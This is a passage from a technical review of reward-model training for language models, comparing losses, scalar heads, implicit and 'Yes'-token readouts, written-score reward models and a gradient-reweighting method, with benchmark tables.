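The ranking loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of the 18 combinations of backbone, problem set and solution writer. It beat squared error in only 11, including just one of the six with the largest backbone. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error, another pointwise loss, gave an average gain of 2.3 to 3.1 points, about as much as the ranking loss gained over cross-entropy. PRISM used cross-entropy as its only pointwise loss, so some of the gains it attributes to pairwise training might also be available from a different pointwise loss.

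It is slightly surprising that the ranking loss worked well for best-of-N selection, which compares different solutions, because the loss only compares steps within the same solution. The network's shared weights evidently kept scores comparable enough across solutions for selection.

The losses ranked differently when the task was to find the first wrong step in a solution. The researchers tested the Qwen2.5-Math models on the four parts of ProcessBench, a benchmark in which experts located the errors. They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high only if a model both finds the errors and recognizes solutions that have none.

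| Part of ProcessBench | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level problems | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Average | 28.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 |

Cross-entropy had the best average, even though it was the worst for selecting solutions. The ranking loss may have done worse than cross-entropy here because it provides no threshold for calling a step wrong. The lack of a threshold can't explain the results for squared error, which ties each score to a label, as cross-entropy does, but had the lowest average. The results also varied with the type of problem. Squared error was best by a wide margin on the easiest part and worst on the other three.

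### Why the studies disagree

Sun and colleagues found that cross-entropy on separate labels usually beat the Bradley-Terry loss, while Agrawal and colleagues found the reverse. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways that should matter in theory.

One difference between the experiments is how much text the paired items share. Agrawal and colleagues compared possible next steps that followed the same problem and earlier steps, so most of the text was identical and the pairwise loss could cancel its effect. Sun and colleagues compared whole answers written independently, which share a prompt but often little else.

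Agrawal and colleagues also changed the weights of a language model that had already learned to judge steps. Their explanation, that pointwise updates damage features shared by correct and incorrect steps, depends on this change. Sun and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed, so neither loss could damage or improve the features. Their result applies directly to small models trained on a frozen backbone. It is only suggestive when developers train the backbone together with the head, as they usually do.

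The measures differed too. Best-of-500 selection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a false-positive rate also depends on their level, which a Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

In Sun and colleagues' runs, the pairwise loss did better than the pointwise classifier when the labels were accurate and worse when they were not. *HelpSteer2-Preference* shows that label quality can't be the whole explanation, because its preferences were carefully filtered and regression still did slightly better than every pairwise loss trained from scratch. However, its regression model learned from ratings of how good each answer was, while Sun and colleagues' classifier had only wins and losses.

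Most of these differences would disappear in an experiment that trained the whole network on human preference pairs, tuned each loss separately, and split the same pairs into individually labeled responses for the pointwise run. Repeating it with pairs whose responses are similar in quality, and with pairs whose responses are very different, would show whether the crossover at about 10% wrong labels also occurs outside the simulation.

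## Experiments that change only how the score is read out

Experiments that change only the loss don't measure the effect of replacing the language-model head. Measuring that requires keeping the pairs and the loss fixed while computing the score in different ways, as Razin and colleagues did. Most other tests of readouts also change the text the model reads, or let it write reasoning before it scores an answer, and those changes can matter more than the readout.

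### A "Yes" score is already a scalar head

Suppose a developer shows a language model a prompt and an answer, followed by the question of whether the answer is correct. Let $h$ be the hidden state at the last token of this text, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the rows of the language-model head for "Yes" and "No". The difference between the two logits is

$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h - u_{\text{no}}\cdot h = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

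The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector, $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$, and a scalar head computes the same kind of product. The developer could copy that vector into a scalar head and delete the language-model head, and every answer would keep its score. The ability to rank answers therefore doesn't come from replacing the head. A new head with random weights discards a direction that pretraining has already linked to approval, so training has to find another.

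Replacing the head also changes the normalization. If the softmax covers only the two tokens, the probability of "Yes" is the logistic function of the logit difference above, and training on "Yes" and "No" labels is the same as using the pointwise cross-entropy loss on a scalar score. Usually the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, and ranking answers by the probability of "Yes" can then give a different order from ranking them by the logit difference. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 50% and "No" 10% after one answer, and "Yes" 60% and "No" 30% after another, with the rest going to other tokens. The second answer has the higher probability of "Yes", but the first has the larger logit difference (1.6 versus 0.7).

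For a Bradley-Terry loss, the logit difference is the better score. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a loss computed from them cannot fall below 0.31. Training on the logit difference moves the two rows by equal amounts in opposite directions, so with plain gradient descent their difference changes twice as fast as a single scalar head would at the same learning rate.

### Scoring an answer by its own probability

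The implicit reward model also keeps the language-model head but asks no question about the answer. Its score is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of the first probability is a sum over the answer's tokens:

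$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_k \Big( u_{y_k}\cdot h_k - \log \sum_v e^{u_v\cdot h_k} \Big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden state just before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A "Yes" score multiplies every answer's hidden state by the same vector, but in this sum the answer's own words determine which rows of the matrix count.

Several teams had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than models with a scalar head. One proposed explanation was that implicit reward models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them, because raising an answer's score also makes the model more likely to write it.

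Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one without becoming much more likely to write a correct answer. They multiply the starting model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, greater than one, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. Every correct answer then scores higher than every incorrect one by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor, but the chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most that factor. With a factor of 2.7, a model that was right one time in a million would still be right less than three times in a million.

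The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. The bound is also very loose when $\beta$ is small. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, at which a margin of 1 would allow the probability to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

The experiment on the effects of training used a puzzle about graphs with ten points, some joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. Each of the 1,000 training pairs contained one valid route and one invalid route, and both reward models started from Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

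Both models ranked every training pair correctly. On 200 new pairs, the scalar head was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. That is a difference of two or three pairs, so the readouts were about equally good. The implicit model also wrote one route for each graph in the training and test sets, and none were valid. At least on this puzzle, a model can evidently rank answers by their probability even if it can't write a correct one.

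### How one training step affects other answers

Razin and colleagues' own explanation comes from following a single gradient step. They freeze the backbone, train on one pair, and calculate how the score of some other answer changes. For a scalar head, the change is

$$\Delta r = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\;\bar h\cdot(h_c - h_r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the margin of the training pair and $\bar h$ the other answer's hidden state. The score rises if $\bar h$ is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The words of the answers matter only through these hidden states. If the backbone gives two paraphrases similar hidden states, then raising one's score raises the other's too.

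For the implicit model, every token of the other answer interacts with every token of the training pair. Consider a token $a$ in the other answer and a token $b$ in the chosen answer. Their contribution to the change is proportional to

$$\rho\,(h_a\cdot h_b), \qquad \rho = [a=b] - P_b(a) - P_a(b) + \sum_v P_a(v)\,P_b(v)$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the hidden states just before the two tokens, $P_a$ and $P_b$ are the next-token probabilities computed from them, and $[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Tokens of the rejected answer contribute in the same way but with the opposite sign.

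This can go wrong when two words mean the same thing. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% and "sure" 30%, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens. The chosen answer uses "yes". If the other answer also uses "yes", $\rho$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34, and its score rises. If it uses "sure", $\rho$ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46, and its score falls, even though the hidden states are identical. Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely makes its synonyms less likely.

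The effect reverses for the rejected answer, where lowering the probability of "no" can raise the probability of "nope". An implicit reward model could therefore rank paraphrases in the wrong order and do worse than chance.

The researchers also prove an extreme version of this result for answers one token long. If the test answers are tokens that never appeared as answers in training, their rows in the language-model head never change. The implicit model then scores any two of them equally and gets 50% accuracy, however long it trains. The scalar head can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. This setting favors the scalar head because it uses the hidden state after the backbone has processed the answer. The implicit model uses the hidden state before the answer, so its only information about the new token is the unchanged row.

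### Paraphrases, translations and unfamiliar subjects

The calculations assume a frozen backbone, but Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments. In a simple test, each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement. The researchers then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

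Both types of model were always right with the original wordings. With the new wordings, the scalar head was still always right, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time, averaged over four language models and three random seeds. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit model had learned to reverse the order, as the example with "yes" and "sure" suggests it might. Such a complete reversal probably requires answers this short and uniform, where a few words carry all the meaning.

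For a more realistic test, the researchers trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat answers. They started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used three seeds for each. The test data included 200 new UltraFeedback pairs, the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the answers, and math and programming pairs from other datasets. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning. The last column of the table shows results for a model that answers "Yes" or "No", which the researchers trained with a different loss.

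| Test pairs | Scalar head | Answer's log-probability | "Yes" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| UltraFeedback in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |

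On the original and the paraphrased chat answers, the scalar head beat the implicit model in all 18 combinations of language model and seed. Both types of model had fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so they differed in how well they generalized. The gap in French is less certain because, with 200 test pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about three points.

The implicit model did worse even on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, which is a little surprising. Razin and colleagues argue that new answers from the same source are much like paraphrases, since they have similar kinds of content in different words.

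On math and code, however, the implicit model was more accurate than the scalar head, by 22 points on RewardBench's math pairs and about 8 points on its code pairs. The researchers had predicted that the scalar head would have no special advantage on new subjects, but the step-by-step analysis doesn't explain why it should be less accurate, and they leave that question open.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH as training data. On new RewardMATH pairs, both readouts were right about 97% of the time. On RewardBench's math pairs, the scalar head was now right on 98.8% and the implicit model on 51.5%. The implicit model was again more accurate on code, with 74.0% to the scalar head's 60.4%. On chat, neither did better than guessing.

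Training on math raised the scalar head from 51.3% to 98.8% on the same type of pair and lowered the implicit model from 73.7% to 51.5%. These changes probably don't reflect mathematical judgment alone. RewardBench's math pairs combine a human-written solution with a flawed one from a language model, so a reward model that responds to the difference in style can score very high or very low. The results support the claim that the two readouts generalize differently, but they don't show that either is the safer choice for unfamiliar subjects.

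Two further variants, tested with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, help narrow down the cause. A scalar head that used the average hidden state of the whole answer, instead of the last one, behaved like the ordinary scalar head, and an implicit model without the reference probability behaved like the ordinary implicit model. The researchers also found the same pattern with this model and dataset when they used other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

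The scalar head also produced wider margins. The average gap between the scores of two UltraFeedback answers, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, was 1.01 for the scalar head and 0.81 for the implicit model. Razin and colleagues had proved earlier that very small gaps between scores slow down reinforcement learning. But the average gap ignores which answer scored higher, so it also rises when a model scores the worse answer far above the better one.

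### Why "Yes" scores behave like a scalar head

If keeping the language-model head caused the trouble with paraphrases, "Yes" scores should suffer from it too. Razin and colleagues tested this with the design from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a prompt, an answer and a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes". The training loss is

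$$-\log P(\text{Yes}\mid x, y_c) - \log P(\text{No}\mid x, y_r)$$

With a frozen backbone, the effect of one training step again depends mainly on how well the answers' hidden states align. Every answer uses the same rows of the matrix, so it doesn't matter whether the answers share any words. In the test with agreeing and disagreeing answers, the "Yes" model ranked the new wordings perfectly. In the table above, it scored within about four points of the scalar head on every type of test pair, and sometimes scored higher.

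The important difference is therefore whether the score comes from one fixed direction or from the answer's own tokens. A developer can keep the language-model head and still get a score robust to paraphrase.

The gaps between the scalar head and the "Yes" model can't be attributed to the readout, because the "Yes" model was trained with the pointwise loss above and the scalar head with a pairwise loss. The "Yes" model's input also included an extra question. Training the "Yes"-minus-"No" difference with the Bradley-Terry loss would remove the difference in loss, and giving the scalar head the same question would remove the difference in input.

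### What a new head may cost the backbone

A scalar head with random weights could damage the backbone early in training. To widen the margin, the backbone has to separate the hidden states of good and bad answers along the head's weight vector $w$. If $w$ is random, the first steps move the hidden states along a direction unrelated to quality. The head learns at the same time and soon points in a more useful direction, but by then the backbone may have lost some of its pretrained features. Initializing $w$ to $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ would avoid the arbitrary direction, although further training could still damage other features.

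One remedy is to keep the language-model head next to the scalar head and go on training the model to write text. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang and colleagues minimize a weighted sum

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where the second term is a loss on text generation. Both heads use the same backbone, so the text loss discourages changes that would make the hidden states useless for predicting words. After training, the developer needs only the scalar head.

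Cobbe and colleagues used this idea earlier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a model to predict whether a solution would reach the right final answer, and found that training it on ordinary language modeling at the same time worked better than training on the prediction task alone. *Generative Verifiers* likewise adds an optional term to its loss that keeps chosen answers probable. For their scalar head, Cobbe and colleagues took the logit of a special token reserved in the vocabulary and learned one number to scale it and another to shift it, rather than adding a new weight vector.

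A later test of the combined loss gave mixed results. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of reward model on the same 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on new pairs from that collection, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Starting model and training | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
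|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 8B, scalar head with text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 8B, label token | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 8B, GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3B, scalar head | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3B, scalar head with text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3B, label token | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3B, GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

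The text loss improved the larger model by more than three points on all three tests, but it made the smaller model worse on all three. Freezing part of the network, which should also protect the backbone's existing knowledge, lowered the smaller model's accuracy even more. These results don't fit well with the view that a new head generally does serious damage that a text loss repairs. Two models are too few to tell whether size explains the difference, and the best weight for the text loss may differ between them.

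These experiments also test the remedy, not the supposed cause. A more direct test would train two scalar heads that differ only in their starting weights, one random and one copied from the "Yes" and "No" rows.

### Comparing two answers with a label token

The "label token" rows in the table are for joint comparison models. Each model reads an instruction, the prompt and both answers, then predicts the token "A" if the first answer is better or "B" if the second is. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss. Wang and colleagues add label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If the first answer was preferred, the target is 90% "A" and 10% "B" instead of 100% "A".

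Let $d$ be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", and $\epsilon$ the share given to the other label. Using the fact that $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, the smoothed loss is

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon\,d$$

The first term has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalizes large differences. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 1-\epsilon$, which for $\epsilon$ = 0.1 means $d$ = 2.2. Smoothing therefore stops margins from growing without limit as they can under the plain loss, and it would do the same for a scalar head trained on pairs.

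Label-token models only partly resemble Bradley-Terry models, though Wang and colleagues present this formula as a link between them. In a Bradley-Terry model, $d$ is the difference between two scores, each computed from one answer. In a label-token model, the backbone computes a single hidden state $h$ from both answers, and both logits come from $h$. Their difference $d$ is therefore $(u_A - u_B)\cdot h$, the output of a single scalar head applied to the pair. The outputs across pairs need not be consistent with any one set of individual scores, so unlike a Bradley-Terry model, a label-token model can represent cyclical preferences.

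The scalar heads were two to three points better than the plain label-token models on new Unified-Feedback pairs and about six points worse on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar heads overfit more easily, and that the longer and more varied input makes label-token training usefully harder. The label-token models might also benefit from the pretrained rows for "A" and "B", and from seeing both answers at once, which lets them compare details. The experiment changes all of these together, so we can't tell from it how much the readout contributes.

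Before preference training, the complete GRAM method adds a stage that trains the model to write two different answers to each prompt, using the same 400,000 pairs without their labels. On RewardBench, GRAM scored 5.1 points higher than the plain label-token model with 8 billion parameters and 4.8 points higher with 3 billion. Label smoothing without the extra stage changed the average scores by about one point or less, so most of GRAM's gain seems to depend on that stage.

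In a test on summaries, a reward model trained only on 5,000 labeled pairs was 56.5% accurate. Adding the extra stage, which trains the model first on 100,000 general answer pairs, raised accuracy to 71.6%. When the researchers removed everything related to summarization from those pairs, accuracy was still 67.4%. A scalar head could presumably benefit from such a stage too, but the comparison doesn't include a scalar head trained this way.

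The scalar baseline was also fairly weak. The scalar model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 91.5% on RewardBench with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, although it had a much larger backbone and cleaner data. The six-point advantage for label tokens may therefore not hold with better preference data.

### Writing a score as text

A language model can also write its score as text, such as "7.5". It can then score one answer at a time, as a standard reward model does, and explain its judgment before giving the number. Training it on preference pairs is difficult because it produces the number by sampling tokens. The written score is therefore not a differentiable function of the weights, and developers can't simply insert it into the Bradley-Terry loss.

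*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. For each preference pair, the model evaluates the chosen and rejected answers separately, four times each, and writes a critique and a score from 0 to 10 each time. An evaluation of the chosen answer receives a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected answer receives +1 if its score is below the chosen answer's average. Output in the wrong format reduces the reward by 0.5.

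Suppose the chosen answer gets scores of 8, 7.5, 7 and 6 (average 7.125), and the rejected answer gets 7, 6.5, 6 and 5 (average 6.125). The evaluation that gave the chosen answer a 6 gets a reward of −1, and the other seven get +1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The four evaluations of the rejected answer all got the same reward, so they cause no change.

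When annotators had called the chosen answer "much better" rather than "better", Song and colleagues required a gap of at least 1. In the example, only the scores of 8 and 7.5 for the chosen answer and 6 and 5 for the rejected one would then earn +1. This refinement improved the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by an average of 1.1 points on two benchmarks.

As with the Bradley-Terry loss, adding the same constant to all the scores would leave the rewards unchanged. The written instructions limit such shifts because they describe what a score of 2 or 9 should mean.

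Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each evaluation of the chosen answer received the average of $\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ over the four scores of the rejected answer, so the reward kept rising as the gap grew. Training collapsed as the scores became increasingly extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair already in the right order has less influence as its margin grows. GRPO removes this safeguard because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges even tiny differences between them. Rewards that depend only on the order of the scores are therefore safer with GRPO.

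### The effect of written reasoning

To compare IRPM with scalar heads, Song and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, on the same 21,000 human preference pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores differences in style. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and programming.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
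|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training, written score | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Scalar head, squared error | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM, one written score | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| IRPM, average of eight scores | 84.8% | 77.7% | 81.3% |

IRPM was 5.5 points better than the scalar head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the same language model, with no preference training, was already slightly better than that scalar head when it could reason before scoring (first row). Training then added about four points. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the readout with the effect of the extra computation used for reasoning.

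An experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version partly separates these. A model trained to write only a score, with no critique, averaged 71.6% on the two benchmarks, compared with 74.0% with the critique and 67.6% for the untrained model. The critique therefore added about 2.4 points, and training on pairs helped even without it. The score-only model may still have reasoned before answering, since Qwen3 has a thinking mode that doesn't depend on the critique. Song and colleagues didn't train a scalar head at this size.

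Written scores are also coarse. IRPM gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of test pairs, and each tie counted as half right. Averaging two evaluations reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight to 0.47%. Part of the gain from averaging must come from breaking ties, which a scalar head rarely produces.

The extra writing makes IRPM slower than the scalar head. On the same hardware, training took 82 hours for IRPM and 21 hours for the scalar head. When the finished models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, scoring took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 133 seconds with the scalar head.

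### A similar method with its own scoring criteria

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same reward rule. An evaluation of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the average score for the rejected answer, and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger gap. The same rule applies in reverse to evaluations of the rejected answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model is trained with supervision on written evaluations. It scores each answer on a list of criteria, some fixed and some written for the specific prompt.

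With a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive gap, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training. Jian and colleagues blame the constant reward because it lets the model earn the full reward for a negligible gap. But something else in the training setup must also have contributed. If GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, rewards of 1.3 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of +1 and −1, and IRPM trained stably with such a rule.

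Jian and colleagues trained scalar heads on the same preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, "hard pairs" are the RM-Bench pairs where style is most misleading.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no preference training | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, scalar head | 86.3% | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
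| Qwen3-14B, no preference training | 81.9% | 73.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, scalar head | 89.9% | 70.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2% | 80.3% | 73.0% |

The scalar heads scored two to three points higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench but eight to nine points lower on RM-Bench. Most of the RM-Bench gap comes from the hard pairs. On the easy pairs, the scalar head was slightly ahead with 8 billion parameters and slightly behind with 14 billion. Written reasoning seems to help a reward model most when the worse response has the more attractive style.

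The scalar heads also did slightly worse on RM-Bench than the untrained language models. Jian and colleagues take this as a sign that scalar training can damage more general reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the untrained models wrote out their evaluations, while the scalar heads had to produce a number immediately. The fair baseline is the 50% expected from a random scalar head, and training improved on that by a lot.

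The tailored criteria contributed little. In a separate test, the full set of criteria gave a best average of 81.4%, against 80.4% for the fixed criteria alone and 81.2% for the tailored criteria alone. IRPM has no such criteria and no supervised stage, but with 8 billion parameters it scored 85.7% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench, close to PaTaRM's results. The two methods used different preference data, so the comparison is rough.

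Jian and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-8 selection. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, the scalar head and PaTaRM with 8 billion parameters did about equally well on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. Their choices won 59.9% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. When the weaker Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% and the scalar head's won 14.7%, hardly better than the 14.2% for a random choice. The scalar head helped Qwen3-4B more on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions. It raised the share of fully correct answers from 66.5% to 76.5%, while PaTaRM raised it to 78.6%.

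In a final test, Jian and colleagues reversed some of the preference labels. With 10% to 20% of labels reversed, the scalar head's best accuracy fell, while PaTaRM's was higher than with clean labels. With half reversed, the scalar head did no better than guessing, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then partly recovered. They credit PaTaRM's reward rule, which averages over several evaluations, and add that the model kept some of the ranking ability from its supervised stage.

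The second explanation is more convincing. When half of the labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about which answer is better, so averaging cannot recover any. Any remaining ability of PaTaRM to judge quality must have come from its pretraining or the supervised stage. The scalar head, by contrast, started with random weights and could learn only from the labels.

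## Measurements of the gradient each pair supplies

A training step adds up the gradients of all the pairs in a batch, so pairs with larger gradients change the weights more. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of a pair's gradient depends both on how badly the model misjudges the pair and on how far apart the backbone places the two answers. Ideally, it would depend only on how badly the model misjudges the pair.

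### Prediction error times distance

For the scalar head, the size of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla_w L_{\text{pair}}\| = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

where the double bars give the length of a vector. The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer being preferred. The second is the distance between the two hidden states.

The formula for the backbone is less direct. Let $J_c$ and $J_r$ be the matrices that list how each answer's hidden state changes with every backbone weight. The backbone's gradient is $-(1-\sigma(m))\,(J_c-J_r)^\top w$, which doesn't contain the distance. Xie and colleagues bring it in with a smoothness assumption, that for some constant $L$

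$$\|J_c - J_r\| \le L\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

In other words, if two answers have nearly the same hidden state, a small change to the backbone moves both hidden states in nearly the same way. The gradient for the whole network then satisfies

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{pair}}\| \le \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h_c-h_r\|\,\sqrt{1+L^2\|w\|^2}$$

The assumption is plausible for two programs that differ by one character. It is less plausible for two unrelated texts that happen to end in similar hidden states, because the backbone may have computed those states in quite different ways. The result is also only an upper bound, so it implies that close pairs have small gradients but not that distant pairs have large ones.

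The researchers therefore measured the gradients. They grouped pairs with nearly the same margin, and so nearly the same prediction error, and found that within each group the gradient grew with the distance. The correlation between the distance and the size of the full gradient of the score difference was 0.93 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. For a Llama model with 3 billion, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training, when the distance accounted for less than half of the variation in gradient size, and 0.93 later on.

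Of RewardBench's four categories, reasoning had the smallest gradients and the closest hidden states within pairs. Many of its pairs are computer programs. In one pair, the programs differ only in that the correct one checks whether j is prime and the faulty one checks n. In another, they differ only in whether the lowest grade is "E" or "E+". In a safety pair, a refusal and a helpful reply to a dangerous request share hardly any text, so the pair changes the weights much more than a programming pair that the model misjudges equally badly.

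Pairs differ even more in how much a gradient step raises their own margin. One step on the head alone raises a pair's margin by the learning rate times $(1-\sigma(m))\,\|h_c-h_r\|^2$. If two pairs have the same error $1-\sigma(m)$ but one pair's hidden states are a quarter as far apart, its margin rises by only a sixteenth as much.

### Rescaling each pair

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

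$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_c-h_r\|+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the average distance is 10, a pair at distance 5 gets a weight of about 2 and a pair at distance 20 gets 0.5. Training treats this weight as a constant. Otherwise the model could lower its loss simply by moving hidden states apart. The distances come from the ordinary forward pass, so the method costs almost nothing.

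The researchers trained both backbones on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They also trained both on the Skywork collection, about 80,000 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected from public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Data and backbone | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | All categories, Bradley-Terry | All categories, NormBT |
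|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, Gemma 2B | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama 3B | 71.7% | 76.9% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2B | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork, Llama 3B | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

(For the Llama model trained on Unified-Feedback with the ordinary loss, Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.2%, but their four category scores average 74.7%.)

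NormBT's gain on reasoning averaged 5.3 points, while the other categories changed by less than 3 points. With five random seeds and half as much data, the gain was 5.2 points, plus or minus 2.1. Among the pairs on which the two Gemma models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated in the closest pairs, as the analysis predicts.

Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. NormBT raised one model's accuracy from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2, but only from 57.9% to 59.0% on RM-Bench and from 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. On RM-Bench's programming pairs, accuracy was about 50% with or without NormBT, which is no better than guessing. The improvement in judging near-identical programs evidently did not carry over to that test.

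Simpler methods also achieved part of NormBT's gain in reasoning accuracy. With the Gemma model and Unified-Feedback, limiting the overall gradient's size raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%. Multiplying the loss by preference strength instead, as in the scaled loss of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raised it to 78.1%. Neither method uses the distance, so perhaps only half of NormBT's gain depends on it.

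There is also a theoretical reason for caution. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the network can represent the true scores, the ordinary unweighted loss gives the most accurate estimates possible in large samples, and any reweighting makes them noisier. NormBT must therefore help for reasons outside that theory, possibly because training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum and leaves the slowest pairs unlearned. All of these models were trained for a single pass with stochastic gradient descent. Developers of reward models commonly use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Adam would not remove the imbalance between pairs within a batch, but the size of the gain might well differ.

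### The risk of amplifying noise

The hidden states of two answers can be close because the answers differ in one small but decisive way, or because they are equally good, in which case the label is nearly random. The ordinary loss gives both kinds of pair little influence, and NormBT gives both more. Under NormBT, a pair at a tenth of the average distance gets ten times the weight of a pair at the average distance, and the weight has no upper limit.

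The distance is the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so a right or wrong label on the same pair gets the same weight. Mistakes would average out as before if many people judged each pair, but most pairs have only one label, so a mistaken label on a near-duplicate could do ten times as much damage.

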